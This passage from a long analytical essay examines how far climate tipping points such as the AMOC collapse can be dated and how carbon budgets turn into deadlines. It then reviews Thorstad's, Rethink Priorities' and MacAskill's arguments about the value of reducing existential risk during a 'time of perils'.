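While the current runs in its normal direction, the right-hand side can never exceed 0.25. At *f* = 0.24, the flow settles at 0.6. If *f* rises to 0.26, no steady flow in the normal direction is possible, so the current fades and then settles into a weak reverse flow of about −0.2. If *f* then falls back to 0.24, the flow hardly changes, because the model has two stable states at that level and the ocean is already in the reversed one. To restart the old circulation, *f* has to fall all the way to zero.

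This dependence on history, called hysteresis, is why a tipped system may not recover when the cause goes away. The real ocean has winds, eddies and a complicated sea floor. *Atlantic overturning*, an overview of recent observations, leaves open whether the actual circulation can flip like this.

### From degrees to years

Scientists usually give thresholds for climate tipping points in degrees of global warming, because tipping depends on how warm the planet gets, and when it gets that warm depends partly on what people do. The standard list comes from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022), which reviewed the literature and estimated thresholds for sixteen systems.

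Converting a threshold into a date also requires a forecast of emissions, which depend on human choices, and an estimate of climate sensitivity, meaning how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas causes. The date depends too on how slowly the system responds, and ice sheets respond very slowly.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C per decade. The last column of the table converts warming levels into rough dates by assuming that this pace continues.

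| System | Threshold, with range (Armstrong McKay and colleagues) | Time to unfold after crossing | Year warming reaches the threshold, with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | About 10 years | 2030 (already passed–2048) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | About 10,000 years | 2030 (already passed–2085) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | About 100 years | 2104 (2048–2196) |
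| AMOC | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | About 50 years | 2122 (2026–2271) |

Uncertainty about the AMOC's threshold alone spreads the date for crossing it over 245 years. Forster and colleagues also give a likely range for the pace of warming, 0.2 to 0.4°C per decade, which puts the AMOC's central date anywhere from about 2090 to the mid-2150s. If warming stops at 2.5°C, it never reaches the central threshold for the AMOC or the Amazon, so neither has a central date.

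The coral estimate has since come down. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, an international assessment led from the University of Exeter, puts the reefs' threshold at 1.2°C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C, and concludes that the reefs are already crossing it. The current rate of warming implies that temperatures passed 1.2°C around 2019. The top of the range is still a few years away, so the conclusion is likely rather than certain. But on the central estimate, the deadline for saving the reefs by cutting emissions has already passed.

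Even an exactly known threshold in degrees might not be enough to date a collapse of the AMOC. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, argue that the AMOC's stability depends on how fast the planet warms. In their climate model, when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming because the deep ocean had time to adjust along with the surface. When carbon dioxide rose faster, the AMOC collapsed at about 2°C. According to Forster and colleagues' figures, the actual rise since 2019 has averaged 2.6 parts per million a year, about five times the slow rate. These results come from one model, but if they hold, the table's central date of 2122 is much too late, and slowing the warming would reduce the risk of collapse even if its final level stayed the same.

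### Reading a date from sea temperatures

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) made the most direct attempt at a date. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, they looked for signs in the historical record that the current is losing stability, and extrapolated them to estimate when it would collapse, without using a temperature threshold.

Instruments have monitored the AMOC continuously only since 2004. For a longer record, "Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation" uses sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region south of Greenland that the current helps to warm. It subtracts twice the average change in sea temperature worldwide to remove the effect of global warming, and treats the remainder as a "fingerprint" of the AMOC's strength.

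As a system nears a tipping point, small disturbances push it further and it recovers more slowly, like a marble nudged in a bowl that is becoming shallower. Two warning signs then rise. The variance measures how widely the fingerprint swings, and the autocorrelation measures how much each month resembles the month before. If *α* is the speed of return and *σ* the strength of the random disturbances, the variance is *σ*²/2*α*, so halving the speed of return doubles the variance.

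Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that both quantities had risen above their normal range by about 1970. To estimate a date, they assumed that the AMOC has the simplest kind of tipping point and has been approaching it at a steady rate since 1924. In that model, the remaining distance to the tipping point is inversely proportional to the square of the variance. If, to use invented figures, the variance had doubled between 1924 and 2020, the distance would have shrunk to a quarter of its original length. Covering the first three quarters would have taken 96 years, so the last quarter would take another 32 and the AMOC would tip in 2052.

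Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's corrected estimate, from a method that fits the whole model to the data at once, is 2065, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. The original publication gave an interval of 2025 to 2095, which many news stories repeated. Their 2025 *Author Correction* fixed a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years.

They did test one of their choices. When they subtracted the global average once, as earlier researchers had, instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123. They preferred subtracting it twice because that best matched some direct measurements of the current.

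### How much of the date comes from the assumptions

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same method to artificial data from a simple linear system that cannot tip. The system had a downward trend and random disturbances that lasted longer as time went on. The method still predicted a tipping date every time, because its equations assume that there is a tipping point and leave only the date to be estimated.

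Ben-Yami and colleagues then repeated the calculation with other temperature records. Ships took few measurements in the 1800s, so the makers of these records have to fill large gaps, and their methods differ. In the record that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, the gap-filling damps the early swings, which makes the variance appear to grow over time. With the same fingerprint from a different record, the estimated tipping date moved from this century to the 3000s. With other fingerprints, it was sometimes infinity. Ben-Yami and colleagues put the full range at 2050 to infinity, while the university's summary, *Not the day after tomorrow* (2024), gives 2050 to 8065.

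The assumption of steady movement toward the tipping point also depends on future emissions. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that the warming effect of carbon dioxide would keep rising at a constant rate only in an extreme scenario, in which the world makes no effort to cut emissions and its fossil-fuel economy grows rapidly. So even if the rest of the method were right, 2065 would be a date for a world without climate policy.

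In April 2026, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues raised a stronger objection in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. They replaced the original equation with a slightly more flexible one, which allows a tipping point but doesn't require one. It fitted the fingerprint at least as well and predicted that the AMOC would keep weakening smoothly without tipping. When they generated artificial histories from this equation and applied the original method to them, it predicted a collapse in the middle of this century, even though these histories led to no collapse.

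They also found that the 95 per cent interval was too narrow even under the method's own assumptions. In simulations where the true tipping year was 2174, the procedure gave an interval at least as early as the published one about 15 per cent of the time. Much of the narrowness came from a penalty that the fitting procedure places on small values of one parameter.

| Analysis of the AMOC's tipping date | Range |
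|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, main estimate | 2037–2109 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, global average subtracted once | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues, penalty removed | 2042–2834 |
| Morr and colleagues, penalty removed and code improved | 2042–5108 |
| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version | 2055–2512 |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues, several records and fingerprints | 2050–never |

The early ends of these ranges fall between 2037 and 2075, and the late ends run from 2109 to never. The criticism therefore removes the reason to think that a collapse by 2109 is nearly certain, but leaves a collapse around mid-century possible. The early end matters most to someone planning by deadlines. However, every range with an early end assumes that the AMOC is heading for a tipping point, which Morr and colleagues say the data can't establish.

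Neither group of critics denies the danger. Ben-Yami and colleagues think the evidence that the AMOC has become less stable is much more robust than any predicted tipping date, because detecting a loss of stability requires fewer assumptions. Niklas Boers, who worked on both papers, concludes that such large uncertainties call for more caution than a precise date would. That is a fair argument for cutting emissions, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether an action that takes thirty years will be in time.

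### What climate models add

Climate models calculate the movement of water, heat and salt from physical laws, and most of them project less dramatic change than the extrapolations do. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 models to extreme greenhouse gas levels or large inputs of fresh water. The AMOC weakened in every model but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water up to the surface and water has to sink elsewhere to replace it. The researchers consider a collapse this century unlikely, defining collapse as a flow below 6 sverdrups (6 million cubic metres of water per second).

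One worry about such models is that most leave out meltwater from Greenland. Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, added a high but plausible amount to one model and ran it to 2300 under very high emissions. The flow fell gradually, in step with total emissions, to about 3.5 sverdrups, compared with 7.5 without the meltwater.

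They also tested whether the AMOC would recover. Starting in 2250, they lowered carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year for 170 years, until it was back at its 2015 level, and switched off the extra meltwater. The AMOC recovered to around 20 sverdrups within fifty years of carbon dioxide reaching that level. In an earlier comparison without Greenland's meltwater, the AMOC recovered fully in seven of eight models once carbon dioxide came back down.

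This is encouraging, with some reservations. A flow of 3.5 sverdrups is below Baker and colleagues' limit, so the model did produce something very like a collapse, though a slow one. The recovery required removing an enormous amount of carbon dioxide, and nobody could simply stop a real ice sheet from melting. Models may also overstate the AMOC's stability. According to Mehling and colleagues, no model in the last report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, showed an abrupt collapse this century, yet the panel lowered its confidence in that finding from high to medium.

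In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) slowly added a great deal of fresh water to a full global climate model until the AMOC tipped. They found a physical warning sign, which is the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They concluded that the present circulation is moving toward tipping, but gave no year for it.

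Even a clear warning that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will collapse might come too late to prevent it. In a detailed ocean simulation by van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Such a shift would be hard to miss, but rebuilding an energy system also takes roughly a few decades. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, a research review, cites an estimate that detecting a decline by direct measurement takes between 29 and 67 years of data from the instruments installed in 2004, so it would happen between 2033 and 2071. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found statistical warnings in a climate model up to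 250 years before collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

### Carbon budgets

The climate dates that appear most often in public debate come instead from carbon budgets. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below some level of warming. Scientists can calculate a budget because warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes.

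Forster and colleagues estimate that, from the start of 2026, people could emit about 130 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming under 1.5°C. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025, and they expect other gases and pollutants to add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or around 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of that period. People had emitted most of that by the end of 2025, and a small allowance for effects such as thawing permafrost brings the remainder down to about 130 billion tonnes.

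Emissions are about 42 billion tonnes a year. Dividing the budget by that number gives a date.

| Chance of staying under 1.5°C | Budget from January 2026 (billion tonnes) | Years at current emissions | Budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | September 2026 |
| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | Late 2027 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | Early 2029 |
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 | End of 2030 |
| 17% | 340 | 8.1 | Early 2034 |

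The date for a two-in-three chance of staying under the limit is about fourteen months earlier than the date for an even chance. The dates in the top and bottom rows are more than seven years apart, yet the rows differ only in how much risk a person will accept, which science can't decide. The choice of limit affects the date even more. For an even chance of staying under 2°C, the budget is 1,050 billion tonnes, which would last until about 2051.

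The probabilities also cover only one uncertainty, how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues say that success or failure in cutting other gases, such as methane, could shift the budget by around 200 billion tonnes either way. That is nearly five years of emissions, and more than the entire budget of 130 billion tonnes.

These dates mark when a budget would run out at constant emissions. A deadline for action has to come earlier, because emissions can't drop from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero overnight. If they fell in a straight line, a budget of 130 billion tonnes would last a little over six years, and the world would have to reach zero by early 2032. The climate economist Gernot Wagner and the engineer Constantine Samaras point out in their 2019 article *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* that a car sold in 2020 could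 still be on the road in 2040, and that some American coal plants have run since the 1950s. Because cars and power plants last this long, the last date for starting on a path that never exceeds 1.5°C has almost certainly passed. People could still bring warming back down to 1.5°C later by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

### Where "12 years" came from

The best-known climate deadline is also about 1.5°C. In a special report in October 2018, the IPCC said that staying within that limit would require the world to cut emissions by about half by 2030 and to net zero by around the middle of the century. Wagner and Samaras describe how headlines then dropped the "about" and the "around", and how a milestone on one route to a temperature goal became a countdown to catastrophe. Campaigners took up the number twelve, for the years between 2018 and 2030.

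The IPCC's 2030 date therefore marks neither a predicted event nor a last chance. If carbon dioxide emissions fell steadily from 42 billion tonnes a year in 2018 to half that in 2030 and zero in 2050, reaching those two levels five years later, in 2035 and 2055, would add about 160 billion tonnes, or roughly 0.07°C of warming. That would be harmful, since every tenth of a degree makes extreme heat and crossed thresholds more likely, but the world would look much the same on either path. Wagner and Samaras quote the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who compares climate change to a slope rather than a cliff, and they argue that it will never be too late to cut emissions.

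One defence of a deadline of ten or twelve years is that it is about right for practical purposes, because it is long enough to replace a lot of machinery and short enough to make people begin. This defence rests on lead times and would apply equally well to any other decade.

### Irreversible and existential

A climate system can tip irreversibly without causing an existential catastrophe, which has to be permanent and drastic for humanity. Coral reefs can disappear for thousands of years without meeting that standard. So can the Greenland ice sheet, which holds enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres. Losing it would submerge many of today's coastal cities, but this would take longer than cities have existed on most of those coasts.

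An AMOC collapse would cause damage faster. It would shift the monsoons of India and the Sahel, which a great many people depend on for food, and change the climate of Europe and North America. The death toll could be very high. It is much harder to explain how a collapse would stop humanity from ever recovering, particularly if the circulation could return over a few centuries.

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. This estimate fits with his remarks to Fitch. For example, if very severe climate change had a 10 per cent chance of happening and a 1 per cent chance of then causing such a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 1 in 1,000. Both inputs are judgements, and nobody has data on whether civilisation would survive 6°C of warming.

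*Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argues that this ignorance is partly a choice, because researchers have concentrated on moderate warming and studied warming of 3°C and above much less than its likelihood warrants. The paper calls for research into how climate change could cause mass deaths and set off wars, political breakdown or financial crises that make one another worse. It also raises the possibility that a hotter world would be too weak to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

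Kemp and colleagues are right that a low estimate based on little research deserves little confidence. But a shortage of research isn't evidence that the true figure is high, and they don't claim that extinction is likely. If their research programme led Ord to raise his estimate of the existential risk from climate change tenfold, to 1 in 100, it would be much higher than his estimate for nuclear war but still a tenth of his estimate for AI.

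They do show that a change can be existential without being irreversible in itself. A decade of failed harvests would end and the climate could recover, but if the hunger led nuclear powers into a war that civilisation never recovered from, the loss would be permanent. This danger grows with each tenth of a degree of warming and has no threshold year, so to the extent that climate change is an existential risk, it behaves mostly like a state risk. Among the systems with estimated thresholds, coral reefs come closest to having a firm date, but their loss is among the least likely to make a civilisation collapse.

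## How much it is worth to survive a dangerous period

The third premise of the argument from a deadline is that surviving the danger is worth far more than progress on other goals. People usually defend it by pointing out that humanity could last for billions of years, and that a catastrophe would destroy that whole future. But surviving one danger doesn't guarantee that future, because a later danger could still end it. Because of this, as the philosopher David Thorstad has shown, a higher estimate of existential risk can make it harder to show that reducing the risk has enormous value.

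### If the risk never falls

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad begins with a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, *r*. The model treats every such catastrophe as extinction, so nothing has value afterwards.

Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of every century, weighted by the chance of getting through it, gives:

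value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth 999*v* if the risk is 0.1 per cent a century, but only 4*v* if it is 20 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent and will stay there should therefore expect the future to be worth four centuries, however long the Earth remains habitable.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century's *v* plus the future beyond it, which together come to *v*/*r*. So the action is worth:

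*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out, so removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 per cent, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. If the risk is 2 per cent, removing a tenth raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. A higher risk means that removing a tenth of it improves the chance of survival more, but it reduces the value of surviving in the same proportion. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

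A tenth of a century is still ten years of life for everyone on Earth, which would justify a very large budget. But other goals can compete with reducing the risk, especially when an action reduces it only slightly. With eight billion people alive, removing a trillionth of this century's risk is worth about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

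He tries several ways to defend the high value, but most work badly for people who think the risk is high. One is to measure risk reductions in percentage points instead of proportions, since cutting the risk from 20 to 10 per cent may be harder than cutting it from 2 to 1. But removing one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* when it is 2 per cent, so the reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Another is to suppose that an action cuts the risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, in this century and every later one. That is worth only five-ninths of *v*, because a civilisation facing an 18 per cent risk each century still doesn't last long.

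A more promising idea is that later centuries will be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v*. If it grows with the square of the time, the cut is worth 4.5*v*, and if it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5*v*. But growth increases the value of cutting the risk far more for people who think the risk is low. If the risk is 0.2 per cent, cutting it by a tenth is worth 50*v*, about 50,000*v* and about 75 million *v* under the same three kinds of growth.

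### If safety follows

Assuming that risk falls after this century has a much larger effect. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v* (this century plus a future worth 999*v*), and the whole future is worth 80 per cent of that, or 800*v*. Removing a tenth of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but that is now worth 20*v*, or 200 times as much as before. The action and the present danger haven't changed, so the whole increase comes from the lower risk in later centuries. A near danger therefore greatly increases the value of reducing risk only if lasting safety follows it.

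This is the time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad's general version has *N* centuries at the high risk *r*, followed by permanent safety at a much lower level. If *S* is the value of a future that starts at the lower level, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed *fv*. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, which provides nearly all the value when safety is near. The table applies the formula to an action that cuts a 20 per cent risk by a tenth. Thorstad gives the results for two or more centuries of danger, and the column for one century follows from the same formula.

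| Risk per century after the danger | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

The values fall from left to right because humanity has to survive every dangerous century before it reaches safety. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, it has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

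A near event date helps here because it is evidence about how long the danger lasts, which determines the column of the table. Parfit's "next few centuries" belong around the third or fourth column, while a danger that arrives with advanced AI and ends within decades belongs in the first. But a near date is not evidence about which row applies, and moving from the top row to the bottom one multiplies the value by a hundred.

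### Space, wisdom and wealth

Anyone who expects existential risk to fall from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent a century has to explain a 200-fold drop. The dangers people worry about most come from new technology, and there will be more technology later, so one might naturally guess that the risk will rise.

Sagan, like Parfit, answered that people would settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. *High risk, low reward* accepts that this would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimates all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 this century, out of a total existential risk of 1 in 6. Removing every natural risk would lower the total from 16.67 to 16.66 per cent. Thorstad doubts that an AI in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and thinks people able to release a pandemic here could probably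 carry it to Mars.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković has a better version of the argument. If nothing travels faster than light, people spread across many light years would have years of warning before a disaster reached them. That might protect our descendants many millennia from now, but the table shows how little such distant safety is worth today. Some writers think settling space would add to the danger, for example by causing wars.

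Another hope is that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares civilisation to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen soon or how it would lower the risk so much. With greater unity, for example, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people might begin to care about everyone. It would then have twenty times as many lives to protect, so it might value safety up to twenty times as much. Thorstad considers this increase far short of what the hypothesis requires.

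That calculation limits how much people would want safety, not how much safety they would get. Spending twenty times as much on a problem might reduce it by a factor of two or two thousand. Engineers have cut the failure rates of some machines by more than a factor of 200, although they rarely faced anyone trying to make the machines fail. Thorstad is right that Ord's case lacks a mechanism, but his own figure of twenty doesn't limit what a united humanity could do.

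The most developed argument is economic, and Thorstad thinks it is among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should put a growing share of their resources into safety. In a 2020 version of the growth model described earlier, Aschenbrenner showed that under a range of conditions, a society that did this would push existential risk toward zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, but that the worst risks come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could push them toward it.

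His other objection, which applies more widely, is that the result assumes society divides its resources in the best possible way. Safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer others to pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version treats the technologies as the source of danger, which answers part of the first objection. The second objection remains, and people who call existential risk badly neglected can't easily assume that society will spend the right amount on reducing it.

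### Protection by advanced AI

One argument is that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for a single paper. But it matters most to an argument from an AI deadline, since it is the only argument for an end to the perils on which safety could follow within decades.

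Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, examined it for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good. On this view, the main danger now is AI with aims of its own, and an AI with the right aims would remove that danger along with the others. It could block hostile AI systems and help to prevent pandemics, and it could let people spread through space. Bernard breaks the case into 18 premises, which fall into four groups:

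- Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it.
- Aligned AI would bring every existential risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
- The future that follows would be very long, very large and good.
- Morality gives that future overwhelming weight.

Every premise is open to some doubt. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or speed up the invention of new weapons more than it improves defences. Humanity might get through this danger and then face another. The future could also be long but bad, for instance if it contained enormous numbers of suffering animals. Bernard doesn't assign probabilities to the premises, but he thinks it reasonable to give the whole case a low probability, possibly below 1 per cent.

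Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can produce such a figure. If 18 independent premises are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 1.8 per cent. But the premises are less independent than this calculation assumes. An AI able to prevent every engineered pandemic would probably be able to police other AI systems too. Bernard calls the premises placeholders and allows that some may not be necessary. Several of them concern whether AI is dangerous at all, and if those are false, the world is safer than the argument's defenders fear.

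More importantly, lasting safety doesn't have to be probable for surviving the dangerous period to be worth a lot. One defender whom Bernard quotes argues that, on a logarithmic scale, a 50 per cent chance of lasting safety gives civilisation nearly the same life expectancy as certainty would. In the earlier example, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 20*v* if safety follows and 0.1*v* if the risk never falls, so even a small chance of safety greatly raises the expected value.

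| Chance that lasting safety follows | Expected value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 0.3*v* |
| 10% | 2.1*v* |
| 50% | 10*v* |
| 100% | 20*v* |

Someone who thinks lasting safety has only a one-in-ten chance should value the action about twenty times as highly as someone who rules lasting safety out. Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils still matter a great deal, because going from certainty to a one-in-ten chance removes about 90 per cent of the value. But the remaining value is far more than 0.1*v* unless the probability of lasting safety is a few per cent or less. Below that, the case depends on small chances of enormous gains. Some people accept such gambles, but Bernard points out that they can lead to fanaticism, where a tiny probability of a vast reward overrides everything else, and that decision theories which give less weight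 to small probabilities avoid this.

A single system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe would also be powerful enough to impose an inescapable dystopia, which is one of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe. Such a system would make us safe only if it, or whoever controls it, stayed benign for a very long time.

### Rethink Priorities' models

Thorstad's models use time steps of a century, which are too long for studying a danger that might be over by 2040. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, also written for Rethink Priorities, uses steps of a year and considers many ways that both the risk and the value of the world could change over time.

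In one worked example, humanity faces a 20 per cent risk spread over the next hundred years, then a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent a century. The world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Without any action, the future is worth about 5,117 years like the present. Halving the risk for the next five years raises that to about 5,145, a gain of about 28.6 years of the whole world's existence.

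Most projects could not come close to halving existential risk, even for five years, so Muñoz Morán also calculates the value of removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. The results below express his figures as the amount of time in today's world that would have the same value.

| Path of the risk | If each year is worth the same | If value grows in proportion to time | If value grows with the cube of time |
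|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 1 day | 4 months |
| One dangerous period, then safety | 3.2 days | 11 months | 54,600 years |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 9 months | 44,100 years |
| Gradual decline | 4.6 hours | 27 hours | 7 months |

A second dangerous period, after a long stretch of safety, reduces the value of surviving the first by less than a fifth. The loss is small because humanity still gets the long safe stretch and has a good chance of surviving the second period. A single return of danger therefore does little to weaken the case for putting existential risk first, though the case fails if the danger never really ends.

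The assumption about growth matters much more. With a single dangerous period, assuming cubic rather than constant growth multiplies the value of surviving it by about six million. Nobody has evidence about the value of the world in the distant future that could settle a disagreement that large.

The bottom row shows that a gradual decline in risk adds almost nothing to the constant case, but much depends on how fast the risk declines. If it starts at 20 per cent and halves every century, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If it falls more slowly, to 10 per cent, then 6.7, then 5, following the pattern 20/*n*, a catastrophe is eventually certain, although it may take a very long time. A constant risk of even 0.01 per cent a century leaves almost no chance of lasting a billion years. People who expect humanity to survive that long must believe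 that the risk will keep falling quickly.

Muñoz Morán also varies how long an action's effect lasts, which he calls its persistence. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last only until the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. With one dangerous period and constant value, an effect that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five. Extending the effect from 50 years to 500 only roughly doubles its value, because most of the danger is over after the first 50. He suspects that effects rarely last longer than 50 years. If the dangerous period is short and falls around the arrival of advanced AI, 50 years would be long enough to cover it.

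### Risks from other sources

People who work on one risk can easily forget the others, a mistake that Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls ignoring background risk. For example, preventing an engineered pandemic saves the whole future only if no other catastrophe destroys it.

His example is a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent. They assumed that, without such a disaster, ten billion people would live on Earth for another million years. Thorstad recalculated the cost of each year of life saved after adding the other existential risks. He then also assumed that the programme would reduce the risk only in the present century, since few programmes last for thousands of years. These are the results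 for one of their three estimates of biological risk, which puts it at 0.005 to 0.014 per cent a century:

| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | $18–50 |
| Total existential risk is 20% a century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk is 20%, and the programme works only this century | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk is 1%, and the programme works only this century | $1,800–5,000 |

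Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With both corrections, the biological programme costs far more than that on this estimate of the biological risk. On the highest of the three estimates, it costs $250 to $1,000 per year of life if the total risk is 20 per cent, but only $13 to $50 if the total risk is 1 per cent. His calculation assumes that the total risk never falls, so it shows how weak the case looks without a time of perils.

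The same point applies to AI. Ord estimates the total risk this century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves 1 in 15 for everything else. Suppose people remove the whole AI risk, but the other risks continue at 1 in 15 every century. Surviving this century is then worth 15*v*, and raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points is worth 1.5*v*. If safe AI also brings the total risk in later centuries down to 0.1 per cent, the same ten points are worth 100*v*. So the strongest case for preventing an AI catastrophe depends on how much safe AI would reduce other risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

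### Whether this is the most influential time

If the time of perils hypothesis is true, people alive now may have more influence over the future than almost anyone who will ever live. MacAskill thinks we should be suspicious of any argument for that conclusion. He measures people's influence by the expected good they can do by spending resources directly rather than investing them, so it depends partly on what they know. By this measure, a hunter-gatherer whose choice fixed the course of history was not influential if they had no way of knowing it, even though they lived at a pivotal time.

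He tests the claim that people today are among the most influential ever, for example in the top million out of an astronomical number. The time of perils is one reason to believe it. Another is value lock-in, the idea that a coming technology, most likely advanced AI, will let whoever controls it fix civilisation's values permanently.

MacAskill's first argument against the claim is about base rates. Without other evidence, your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. Similarly, if a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a statistically significant result in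 a typical clinical trial, that ratio is about three. In 2020, MacAskill saw only informal arguments for the claim, and he didn't think they could be three million times stronger than such a result.

One objection is that ordinary evidence often overcomes tiny probabilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe the order we see when someone deals the cards face up. MacAskill agrees, but he thinks the claim about influence is more like dealing the whole pack in perfect order, which should make us suspect that nobody shuffled it. An error in our reasoning is a much more likely explanation than a coincidence. We might make such an error because people notice the events of their own time more than those of other times, and because those who want more action on extinction have a motive to believe the risk is high. He cites Li Si, an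 adviser who urged the ruler of Qin in ancient China to conquer his rivals at once because "this is the one moment in ten thousand ages."

Some facts about the present were very unlikely in advance but are now beyond doubt. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the first two hundred billion is about one in five trillion, yet we can be sure that we are. Being early could bring influence, because humanity still lives on one planet, where anyone can communicate with almost anyone else, and its economy is tiny compared with what it might become.

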